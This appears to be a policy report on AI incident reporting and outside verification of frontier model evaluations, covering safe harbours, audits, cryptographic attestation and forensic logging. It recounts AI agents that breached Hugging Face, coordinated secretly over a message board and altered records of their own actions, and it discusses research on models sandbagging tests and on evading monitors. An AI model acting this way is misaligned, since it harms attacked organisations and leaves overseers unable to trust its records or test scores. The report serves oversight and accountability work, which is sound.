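Penalties could discourage developers from looking for incidents. Suppose a search of old transcripts would turn up ten incidents, and each report would cost the developer $1 million in legal trouble. Without the search, outsiders would discover one of the ten, which would cost the developer $5 million. Searching and reporting would cost $10 million, so a developer that cares only about money would do better not to search. Fines for concealment wouldn't help, because a developer that hasn't found the incidents has nothing to conceal. The state would have to require the search or reduce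 the cost of each report. At $300,000 a report, searching would cost $3 million, which is less than the $5 million cost of not searching.

### Safe harbours

Because developers fear legal exposure, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding them from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in voluntary schemes pay a kind of bond in advance and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith.

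The value of protection to developers depends on how much liability they face. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility when an agent hacks someone, because the main federal computer crime law requires proof of intent. California's attorney general instead used the state's Unfair Competition Law to sue OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he wants civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. A non-profit group had already brought its own suit.

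I don't think the California case is quite a warning against openness, although a cautious company lawyer could read it as one, since OpenAI had published a long report and let in outside investigators before the state sued. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack first, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it quiet, and the attorney general also complained that OpenAI had given too little detail about dozens of other incidents. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

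A spokesperson's statement on the federal task force's 12 November meeting, summarised by CNA, mentions ways for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. For AI developers, it mentions only progress on reporting standards. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's site, claims that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that report incidents. The statement mentions no such limit, and the article dates a Thursday meeting to 14 November, which was a Saturday. The claim needs better confirmation before it is treated as federal policy. Even if it were confirmed, a promise by federal agencies wouldn't bind California's attorney general.

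### What aviation's safe harbour can and cannot do

American aviation has had a safe harbour for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

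The Federal Aviation Administration started what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the account and may call with questions. They stamp the date on the strip, mail it back, and keep no record of the name. They add a version of the account without identifying details to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

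The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report itself to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, a reporter who can produce the stamped strip usually avoids a fine or suspension, though the violation may still go on record. The second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no accident, crime or lack of competence, and if the FAA hasn't found another violation by the reporter in the past five years. The reporter must also have filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

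A "should have known" standard would be a useful addition to AI reporting rules, because developers could no longer avoid a deadline by not looking for incidents. Anthropic reported the police tip nine days after finding it, which would just meet a ten-day limit counted from actual knowledge, while OpenAI took at least 29 days and would miss it. If the limit ran from when a developer should have known, and Anthropic should have read its transcripts in July, Anthropic would have missed it too.

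The system has collected more than two million reports, recently around 100,000 in a typical year. Many describe small mistakes that left no other trace, and researchers use them to study why trained people misread a chart or mishear an instruction. But counts of these reports, like counts of AI incidents, can't show how often such mistakes happen. If NASA gets 600 reports of some mistake one year and 900 the next, pilots may have made it more often or reported a larger share of cases. Two pilots may also report the same event, and a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed has more reason to file. After removing duplicates, analysts can treat the count only as a minimum.

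This is decent evidence that immunity and confidentiality together can produce candid reports, although no experiment separates their effects. Several features of the aviation system would be hard to copy for AI. It protects individuals, while AI incident reports mostly come from companies. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few leading AI developers that readers would have known which one sent an anonymous report about visa forms. The task force also plans to receive notices from developers while it sets up a committee with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which is close to the arrangement that discouraged pilots from reporting in 1975. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the Justice Department wants more routine reporting on AI risks and also plans to use its legal tools as a deterrent.

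The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for airlines is probably a better model for companies. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation promptly, before the FAA finds out, then stops the violation and makes a fix that the FAA accepts. The airline does not get anonymity. Neither programme covers accidents, which airlines must report. A similar rule for AI might protect prompt reports of something like the police tip, but not of the Hugging Face breach.

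Others have proposed such a mixture for AI. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, drew on other industries to argue for combining mandatory and voluntary reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions.

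### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September, GovAI recommended seven changes to state and EU reporting rules. The table shows what I think each might have changed in 2026 and the most obvious objection to it.

| Recommendation | What it might have changed in 2026 | Objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require reports of near misses | Earlier warning from escapes that harmed nobody | Too many trivial reports |
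| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Reports of most cases in the record | Developers may run gentler tests |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI couldn't have limited what investigators examined | Cost, secrecy and a shortage of qualified people |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face would have known whom to call | A misbehaving agent may lose its label, and others could forge it |
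| Specify which data developers must keep | Better evidence of what agents did months earlier | Storage costs and users' privacy |
| Pilot safe harbours | OpenAI might have emailed Australia sooner | Protection for careless companies |
| Require plans for fixes, check them, and share lessons | Other developers might have searched their records earlier | Details may help attackers and rivals |

The objection to near-miss reports is serious. If one in 100,000 of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts contained a near miss, the company would have to send the state 4,810 reports from a single search. NASA handles far more, but it has staff and procedures to do so. As a sensible compromise, developers could periodically summarize minor cases, with counts and a few examples, and file a separate report whenever an agent reached an outside system.

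That compromise would also give developers less reason to make their tests gentler. Evaluators often try to provoke bad behaviour, and a developer that had to report each time they provoked it might not try as hard. If the duty applied only when an agent reached somebody else's system, the developer would not have to report bad behaviour provoked by a harsh test in a sealed environment.

A victim's records of a breach can expire before the developer notifies the victim, which strengthens the case for developers to preserve their own data. A TechRadar article gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. On that schedule, Services Australia's records of the 19 June breach would have expired on 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email and two days after the agency confirmed the vulnerability. The records of the companies that Gemini breached in May would already have expired. GovAI's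 recommendation covers only developers' data, so victims also need quick notice to save their own records.

### What made developers report

The economic explanation suggests that developers report only what outsiders would find anyway. The Hugging Face case fits this well, but the others fit less well. The Philadelphia police's system had marked the false tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. Services Australia hadn't noticed the Medicare breach in nearly three months. Both victims had records, but neither seemed likely to check them. OpenAI and Anthropic told them anyway, which is some evidence of candour.

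But both companies had other reasons to expect exposure by then. Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* were uncovering cases that developers hadn't announced, and former employees were talking. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had said they were searching their records, a claim to have found nothing would also have been hard to believe. Google said nothing until a newspaper called, which fits the economic explanation better.

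Under the technical explanation, developers would prefer to share failures confidentially with each other. The Frontier Model Forum gave them a channel for this, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's search followed OpenAI's public announcement, so Anthropic learned from OpenAI's failure through that announcement, as the public did, rather than through a confidential channel.

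The autonomy explanation predicted that developers would read any legal duty narrowly, but OpenAI did more than expected. It told the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face, even though Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether the law required this. The office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Anthropic told the White House as well as the affected organisations, and Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports that the company plans to disclose new cases as it finds them. Early disclosure may be a way of keeping control, since a company that publishes first chooses which details to release and in what order. This motive is hard to distinguish from sincere concern when both lead to the same report.

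I think developers do report damaging incidents, but mostly after someone else's disclosure has prompted them to look, and on a schedule they set themselves. Nobody has yet offered them a safe harbour. If a state ran a pilot, the main thing to measure would be the time between discovering an incident and notifying the victim, which was nine days for the police tip and at least 29 for Medicare.

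## How an outsider can check an evaluation report

The State Department could compare Anthropic's count of visa applications with its own files. Readers of a model report need another way to check the score, because the test usually ran on the developer's computers and nobody else saw it.

Even a simple report makes several claims, and each needs different evidence. The table uses the invented report on Heron 3, which scored 60% on 500 questions about laboratory mistakes when its safeguards were off.

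| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | How it could be false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test used this model | A fingerprint of the model's weights, taken where the test ran and matched to the product on sale | The developer tested an earlier or weaker version |
| The model faced these questions | The questions, or a fingerprint of them published before the test | The developer swapped some questions afterwards |
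| The conditions were as stated | Full logs, the prompts and the test software | A tool was broken, or the testers made little effort |
| The model got this score | The answers, the answer key and the scoring code | The grader made mistakes |
| The report leaves out nothing relevant | A plan registered before the test and a record of every run | The developer ran the test ten times and reported one run |

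### Transcripts and scoring code

The simplest check is to recalculate the score and look for mistakes, which anyone can do if the developer publishes the model's answers and the code that scored them.

Transcripts also show whether the test worked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires test writers to supply a log in which a person or a leading model completes at least one task. They must also check logs by hand for software failures and test any custom scoring program separately. These checks matter most in tests of dangerous abilities, because a broken tool lowers the score and makes the model look safer than it is.

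But a developer can't safely publish some transcripts, such as those with answers to questions about biological weapons. The developer also supplies the transcripts, so a reader who distrusts it can't rule out that it edited them or picked the best ones.

### Rescoring a random sample

A reader doesn't need to rescore every answer. If a share *w* of the answers have the wrong score, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers includes at least one of them is

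1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ.

If 5% are wrong, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. (On a test with only 500 answers, 56 checks are enough, because the reader never draws the same answer twice.)

For Heron 3, 5% of the answers from one attempt at each question is 25. Mis-scoring that many could move the result by up to five points, slightly more than the four points of sampling error. If only five answers were mis-scored, the reader would need to check 225 for the same chance of finding one, but they could move the result by at most one point, so the extra work is hardly worth it.

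The developer must finalize all the answers and scores before it learns which ones the reader will check. Otherwise, it could correct only those. The reader must also allow for honest disagreement. Heron 3's AI grader agreed with experts on 94 of 100 answers, so an expert who rescored 59 answers would expect to disagree with three or four of the scores even if nobody had cheated. Disagreements are more suspicious if nearly all of them shift the overall score in the same direction.

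### Rerunning the test on withheld questions

Transcripts and rescoring both depend on answers the developer supplied, but an outsider who reruns the evaluation gets new ones. The rerun is more convincing if the questions are new too, because the developer may have trained its model on published questions, deliberately or not.

In July, NIST (2026) launched AITE, a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data in an isolated environment and scores them all the same way. Its first three tasks are in image analysis, according to NIST's announcement, so it doesn't yet check claims about dangerous abilities.

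Suppose an outsider tests Heron 3 on 500 new questions and it scores 56% instead of the reported 60%. The margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about six points, so the gap could easily be luck. A gap of ten points probably wouldn't be, but it wouldn't prove that the developer's report was false, because the new questions might be harder or the outsider's prompts might be worse.

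Outsiders also need access to the right version of the model. A customer could reproduce Heron 3's 22% score with safeguards on, but the 60% score with them off is the one that matters for judging the danger, and only the developer can supply the version without safeguards. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access and in what form. It cites research showing that many rigorous audits require more than sending questions and reading answers. It also warns that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

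Evaluations of agents are harder to rerun. OpenAI explains in its advice on outside evaluations that many older tests treated a model like a chatbot, with one question and one answer, but models now use tools and keep track of information over many steps. To repeat a test of an agent, an outsider needs the same tools and harness as well as the same model.

### What an auditor can establish

An auditor can see material that the developer won't publish, such as test logs, internal messages and unreleased models, and can ask staff what happened. This access helps the auditor check claims that rerunning the evaluation can't settle, including whether the developer followed its own decision rule.

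*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain. Its forecasts for the two highest levels assume that significant investment begins soon after January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | What it can detect | What it can miss | Forecast of readiness |
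| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness; selective use of favourable results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
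| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one on sale, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. Neither level is enough for a reader who distrusts the company. Brundage and colleagues still recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, because the higher levels weren't yet feasible.

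They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. An auditor who only confirms the company's claims might verify that a test ran as described even though the test itself was bad. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a more modest role for outside assessors, who can, where appropriate, confirm a developer's evaluations or claims, add independent methods and supply expertise.

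Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor who is refused access without a good reason should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. The refusal would then count against the company, as silence does in the economic models of disclosure.

### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how two developers let outsiders work in their offices in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses and said some would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Someone who only read Anthropic's documents would probably have missed them.

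In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had planned for two days but agreed to more visits so the investigators could address gaps in their draft. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there was so much material. Their agreement with OpenAI let the company remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the visit's scope and terms.

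Both visits provided deeper access than most outside tests but were much shorter than an AAL-2 audit. Charnock and colleagues recommend a permanent presence because a company can change its models and safeguards within weeks. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two inspectors at each plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

Permanent evaluators may become too friendly with their hosts. Charnock et al. suggest rotating them, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Companies worry that documents they share may end up in court. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the people suing it a forensic report on a data breach, even though the bank argued that the report was legally privileged.

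### Minimum conditions and who pays

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, has tried to define what makes an evaluator independent. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for third-party assessments, covering the evaluators' independence, their access and the openness of their reports. In 2026 the forum added conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. According to Charnock and colleagues, these evaluators should:

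- keep full editorial control of their report
- disclose and manage conflicts of interest
- have no significant commercial ties to the developer
- receive no payment or other reward that depends on the findings

These conditions make it easier to publish bad news, but they don't show that any of the claims in a model report are true. A fully independent evaluator with too little access could honestly report that it found no problem.

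An evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on its findings may still have an indirect financial conflict, because it may hope the developer will hire it again next year. At AAL-3, the evaluator's funding would have to come from a source other than the audited company. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund, starting with a contribution from the Frontier Model Forum's founding members. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats how to collect the money and how to distribute it as separate questions. They need separate answers because a common fund would change little if each company still chose its own evaluator.

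### What Illinois and California require

Charnock and colleagues quote Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The audit covers the duties in one section of the law, including publishing a safety framework that explains, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could probably confirm that a company had met these duties without repeating any of its tests. The audit may therefore show that the company has a testing procedure, but not that a particular score is right.

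California's SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new advanced model to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it doesn't require an audit or assign anyone to check the reports, so a false report can be punished only if somebody discovers it. A stricter bill would have required annual audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. He has since proposed mandatory independent testing.

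The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring a check of the results themselves. It requires independent external evaluators to test the most capable models, except in some cases, such as when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

### A cryptographic commitment

An auditor can vouch for the developer, but readers then have to trust the auditor. Cryptography can reduce how much readers must take on trust, starting with which model the developer tested.

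A commitment works in three steps:

1. Before the test, the developer runs the file of model weights through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short number. The common SHA-256 function gives 64 characters, however large the file is.
2. The developer publishes the hash with a date that it can't change later.
3. After the test, anyone who has the file can calculate the hash again and compare.

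Changing even one weight changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same SHA-256 hash, and trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The developer therefore can't substitute another model later, yet the hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. Hashing a one-terabyte model at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes.

The developer can commit to the questions, the scoring code and the decision rule in the same way. If a secret is short, such as an answer from A to D, an outsider can hash all four letters and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer attaches a long random number to the secret before hashing, and reveals the number later.

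A commitment shows that the developer had a particular file by a particular date, but not that the test used the file or that customers get the same model. To establish that, someone has to calculate the hash on the machine that ran the test.

### What a secure enclave attests

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. It can act as the witness that a commitment lacks:

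1. The enclave loads the test program, the model and the questions.
2. The hardware hashes the program, and the program hashes the model and the questions.
3. The program runs the test. The hardware then signs the hashes and the score with a secret key linked to the manufacturer.
4. An outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hashes with the ones the developer committed to.

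The signed statement, called an attestation, shows that a specific program ran a specific model on a specific set of questions and produced the reported score. This works without the developer showing anyone the weights or the outsider showing the developer the questions. The outsider still has to read the program, because an enclave will produce a valid attestation even if the program's scorer is rigged.

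Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) that the protected mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system from OpenMined, a non-profit, that uses these enclaves to protect both sides. By January 2026 the trials had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

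Enclaves also depend on the secrecy of the signing key. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that an attacker with equipment costing less than $1,000 can extract such keys from up-to-date Intel systems and then forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but the developer that a reader distrusts may own it. It would be safer to run the test in a data centre that neither side controls.

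### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing why. For a model test, it doesn't require trust in a chip maker:

1. The developer commits to the weights.
2. It runs the model on a question and records every step of the arithmetic.
3. It turns those steps into equations, which all hold only if the arithmetic is correct and the weights match the commitment.
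4. It produces a short proof that it knows numbers that satisfy the equations.
5. The outsider checks the proof and learns the answer but not the weights.

The outsider can check billions of steps quickly because the method combines them into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the developer cheats at any step, the developer's polynomial differs from the correct one, and a check at a random point will almost certainly reveal the difference. With a degree of about a trillion and 2²⁵⁴ possible points, the chance of missing it is about one in 2²¹⁴.

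However, producing the proof takes a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving Heron 3's 1,500 answers would take about 16 days. It would actually take much longer, because a leading model is far larger and Heron 3's answers can be up to 20,000 tokens long. Methods have probably improved since 2024, but proofs for a whole test of a leading model still look impractical. These systems also usually round a model's numbers to whole numbers, so the proof applies to a slightly altered copy of the model.

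Even a perfect proof would show only that the committed model gave the reported answers, not that the questions were sensible or that the testers had tried hard. An auditor gives weaker evidence about each answer but can check for many more of the ways a report may mislead.

### The best of ten runs

Selective reporting is the hardest problem to detect, because every fact in a selective report can be true. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 50 questions right. Its score on a single run has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the developer makes ten independent runs and reports only the best, the reported score will on average be about 61%, or about 1.54 standard deviations above the true 50%.

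The transcripts of that run would be genuine, and rescoring would find no mistakes. The commitment, the attestation and the zero-knowledge proof would all be valid. The report could also include a 95% interval. The interval from a single run misses the true value of 50% about 6% of the time, but the interval from the best of ten runs misses it about 28% of the time.

A developer that wants its model to look safe would report the lowest score instead. Suppose, as with Heron 3, that a score below 45% rules out expert-level help. A model with a true score of 50% would score below 45% by luck in about 24% of single runs, but the lowest of ten runs would be below 45% in 94% of cases.

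A rerun gives a fairer estimate of the score, but it can't easily prove that the reported score was picked from several runs. If an outsider repeated the 50-question test and got 50% instead of the reported 61%, the gap would be within the margin of error for the difference, which is about 19 points. Longer tests help more because picking the best run inflates the score less. With 500 questions, the best of ten runs would average only about 53% if the model's true score were 50%.

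Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Because the versions were different models, choosing the best one partly selected for real quality, but some of its lead would still have been luck.

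A developer can prevent selection by registering its plan before the test. The plan would name the model, the questions, the number of runs and the rule for combining their results. If the plan lists ten runs and the report gives one, readers can see that nine are missing. If the developer reports the average of all ten, the estimate goes back to about 50%.

Registering trials in advance probably made a large difference in medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large trials of heart treatments funded by one US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their trials, 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

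Someone also has to compare the report with the plan. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes properly. In the others, researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

AI developers can cheat more easily than medical researchers because they can secretly run a test before registering it. An auditor might spot a hidden training run from the computing it uses, but a 50-question test uses almost none. A safer arrangement would be for an outsider to keep the questions until the developer had registered, then release them into an enclave that counted every run. The developer could still practise on similar questions, but it couldn't choose which of several scores on the real ones to report.

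### When a model underperforms on purpose

These methods check what the model did in the test, but none can yet reliably show whether it could have done better. If a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, its transcripts would still be genuine and its scores correctly calculated. A rerun might give the same low score.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. It couldn't detect underperformance from answers alone when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined the models' internal workings were more promising, but the first team had trained in behaviours that could mislead those methods too.

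Further training worked best, and even one correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the underperforming models' full ability. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. People had also taught the underperforming models to do this, and a model that learned it by itself might behave differently.

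An auditor at AAL-2 or above would have enough access to try such methods, but couldn't promise that they would work. For now, a low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if capable testers tried hard to bring it out. An outsider should therefore have enough access to repeat that effort, including by training the model further.

### How much checking developers accept

Developers have accepted more checking in 2026 than they had to. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. The Hugging Face breach can't explain Anthropic's March pilot, which came months earlier. The technical explanation fits both cases well, since skilled outsiders gained access and found problems that the companies could fix.

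AI companies made larger promises after the breach. In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised outside evaluators "ongoing access" to its offices and systems, and OpenAI's chief executive promised employee-like access. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed support but did not make the same commitment. Under Anthropic's proposal, the company could remove sensitive material from the evaluators' report, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. OpenAI had a broader right to remove material in August, which suggests that distrust has led to better terms.

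As the autonomy explanation predicted, developers have mostly kept control over who checks them and what happens after the checks. They chose METR and Redwood, and in the arrangements Charnock and colleagues describe, evaluators can publish findings or warn the board but can't delay a release. The auditors that the White House accord's signatories are hiring will judge whether internal controls work as intended, which falls short of rerunning a test.

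A company of Anthropic's size could easily afford a $1 million audit, so cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Giving outsiders access to unreleased models and internal records is a more understandable worry, because a leak could help rivals or attackers. But a developer could publish a hash of its test plan for almost nothing and without revealing any secrets. Whether developers start doing this would be a good test of how much checking they will accept.

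## How an outsider can check an incident report

A developer can publish its plan before it tests a model, but nobody can register an incident in advance. By the time people learn of an incident, the agent has usually stopped running, and the only evidence is the records someone happened to keep. The developer holds most of those records, and the agent may have altered some of them. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach faced all of these difficulties, and their reports are the best guide so far to checking an incident.

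### What a rerun can settle

Rerunning the agent once may not reproduce the incident, because the agent may behave differently, but many reruns can show how often it misbehaves. Suppose Anthropic kept the model that submitted the visa applications and gave it the same task 200 times, with a harmless imitation of the State Department's live website. If the model submitted the form there in 8 runs, its estimated rate would be 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%. The reruns would provide a denominator, which incident reports usually lack, but they wouldn't show what happened in May.

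To reproduce an incident, an investigator needs the same model, software and environment. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA therefore ask developers to preserve the environment as well as the model's weights, according to National Law Review. Investigators also need to be able to use what is preserved. OpenAI kept the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but deactivated and encrypted it, so the outside investigators couldn't query it.

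Even with access to the model, outsiders couldn't have reproduced the breach. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent's early message changed what hundreds of others did later, so a second run would have gone differently.

The guidance suggests that a developer replay the agent's recorded steps through its repaired monitoring system to see whether the system now raises an alarm. An outsider could watch this test, but it checks only the repair, not the original account.

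### A log that shows tampering

If a rerun can't settle what happened, the outsider has to rely on logs. A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint that depends on both the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

A real chain would use a function such as SHA-256. The simplified version here multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds the new entry as a number, and keeps the last three digits of the result. The log below records the time and how many forms an agent submitted.

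| Entry | As a number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:01, no forms | 9010 | 0 × 37 + 9010 = 9010 | 010 |
| 09:07, one form | 9071 | 10 × 37 + 9071 = 9441 | 441 |
| 09:12, no forms | 9120 | 441 × 37 + 9120 = 25437 | 437 |

Suppose someone changes the second entry to "no forms", which makes it 9070. Its fingerprint should then be 440, but the log still has 441. A careful forger would correct the second fingerprint, and would then have to change the third to 400. The altered log would then be consistent, and a reader who has only the log couldn't detect the change.

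An outsider who received the number 437 at 09:12 can tell at once. The chain therefore protects against the developer only if somebody else regularly receives the latest fingerprint. If the developer sends it every hour, it has at most an hour in which to rewrite an entry without trace. (Unlike SHA-256, the toy function is easy to cheat, because any two entries with the same last three digits get the same fingerprint.)

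SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or could only say that they had found no evidence of tampering. The Hugging Face investigators could not prove that the transcripts OpenAI gave them were unredacted. OpenAI attested that they were, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

### When the agent affects its own records

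A hash chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. The agents in the Hugging Face case wrongly believed that software would read their transcripts to check how they had done their tasks, and many wanted to change what it would read. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain altered records of the agent's actions. The alterations found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators might have missed more skilful ones.

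Other parts of the record were missing or doubtful. Resets of the agents' machines had wiped an estimated 3–4% of the records of relevant activity. The agents could also have edited their message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained enough control over the server by 19 July. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents did this, but couldn't rule it out.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 trials with known times, half of the estimates were within 12 seconds, but some could be hours off where agents rarely saw a clock. An error of hours is a serious problem for an outsider trying to match the developer's log with the victim's. Pustozerova and colleagues add that clocks on different machines may disagree.

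The October guidance addresses several of these problems. Besides time-stamped logs, it recommends that developers keep logs and monitors out of the agents' reach, and record activity separately in the model, its software, the machine and the network. If an agent alters one record, it may then no longer match the others. The guidance also recommends keeping records of actions that the developers' controls rejected, since a blocked attempt may reveal more about an agent than the steps that worked.

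### Tying an action to an agent

A victim's log may record a request but not who sent it. Hugging Face published its account of the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. The agents had sent some of their requests through a server that another company's customer was renting.

The developer may also have trouble identifying which agent did something. According to OpenAI's technical report, many research runs used the same credential for the server where the agents left messages, so the investigators couldn't identify an agent from the login alone. Instead, they matched the text of the messages with the transcripts. Even then, they at first mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

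Digital signatures would make attribution easier. The sender signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The agents worked this out for themselves, and by the end of 13 July, 19 of them had published keys and signed 429 messages. A developer couldn't rely on these signatures, because an agent can share its key. It would be safer for the developer's network gateway to sign each outgoing request with a key the agent can't reach, and to record which agent made the request.

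Participants in the NIST workshop covered by Internal Report 8621 wanted tighter management of the accounts and permissions that agents use, as ExecutiveGov reports, and up-to-date records of models, agents, infrastructure and outside suppliers. They also noted that cloud companies and resellers may hold records that an investigator needs, and recommended contracts that guarantee notice, evidence and a right to audit. Such contracts would help a company that buys an AI system, but not an organisation whose website an agent visits. NIST plans to work on logging and forensic evidence, though MeriTalk notes that it has set no deadlines.

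### Two reports on the Hugging Face breach

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the breach, and METR and Redwood jointly published a 91-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Its own systems, models and staff | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
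| Period | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Main subject | The sequence of events, the failed safeguards and the repairs | What the agents did, how they cooperated and how they reasoned |
| Outside the scope | A wider review of its response to such incidents, still under way | Causes in training, other victims, the safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs |
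| Final say over the text | OpenAI | The investigators, except that OpenAI could remove non-public information |

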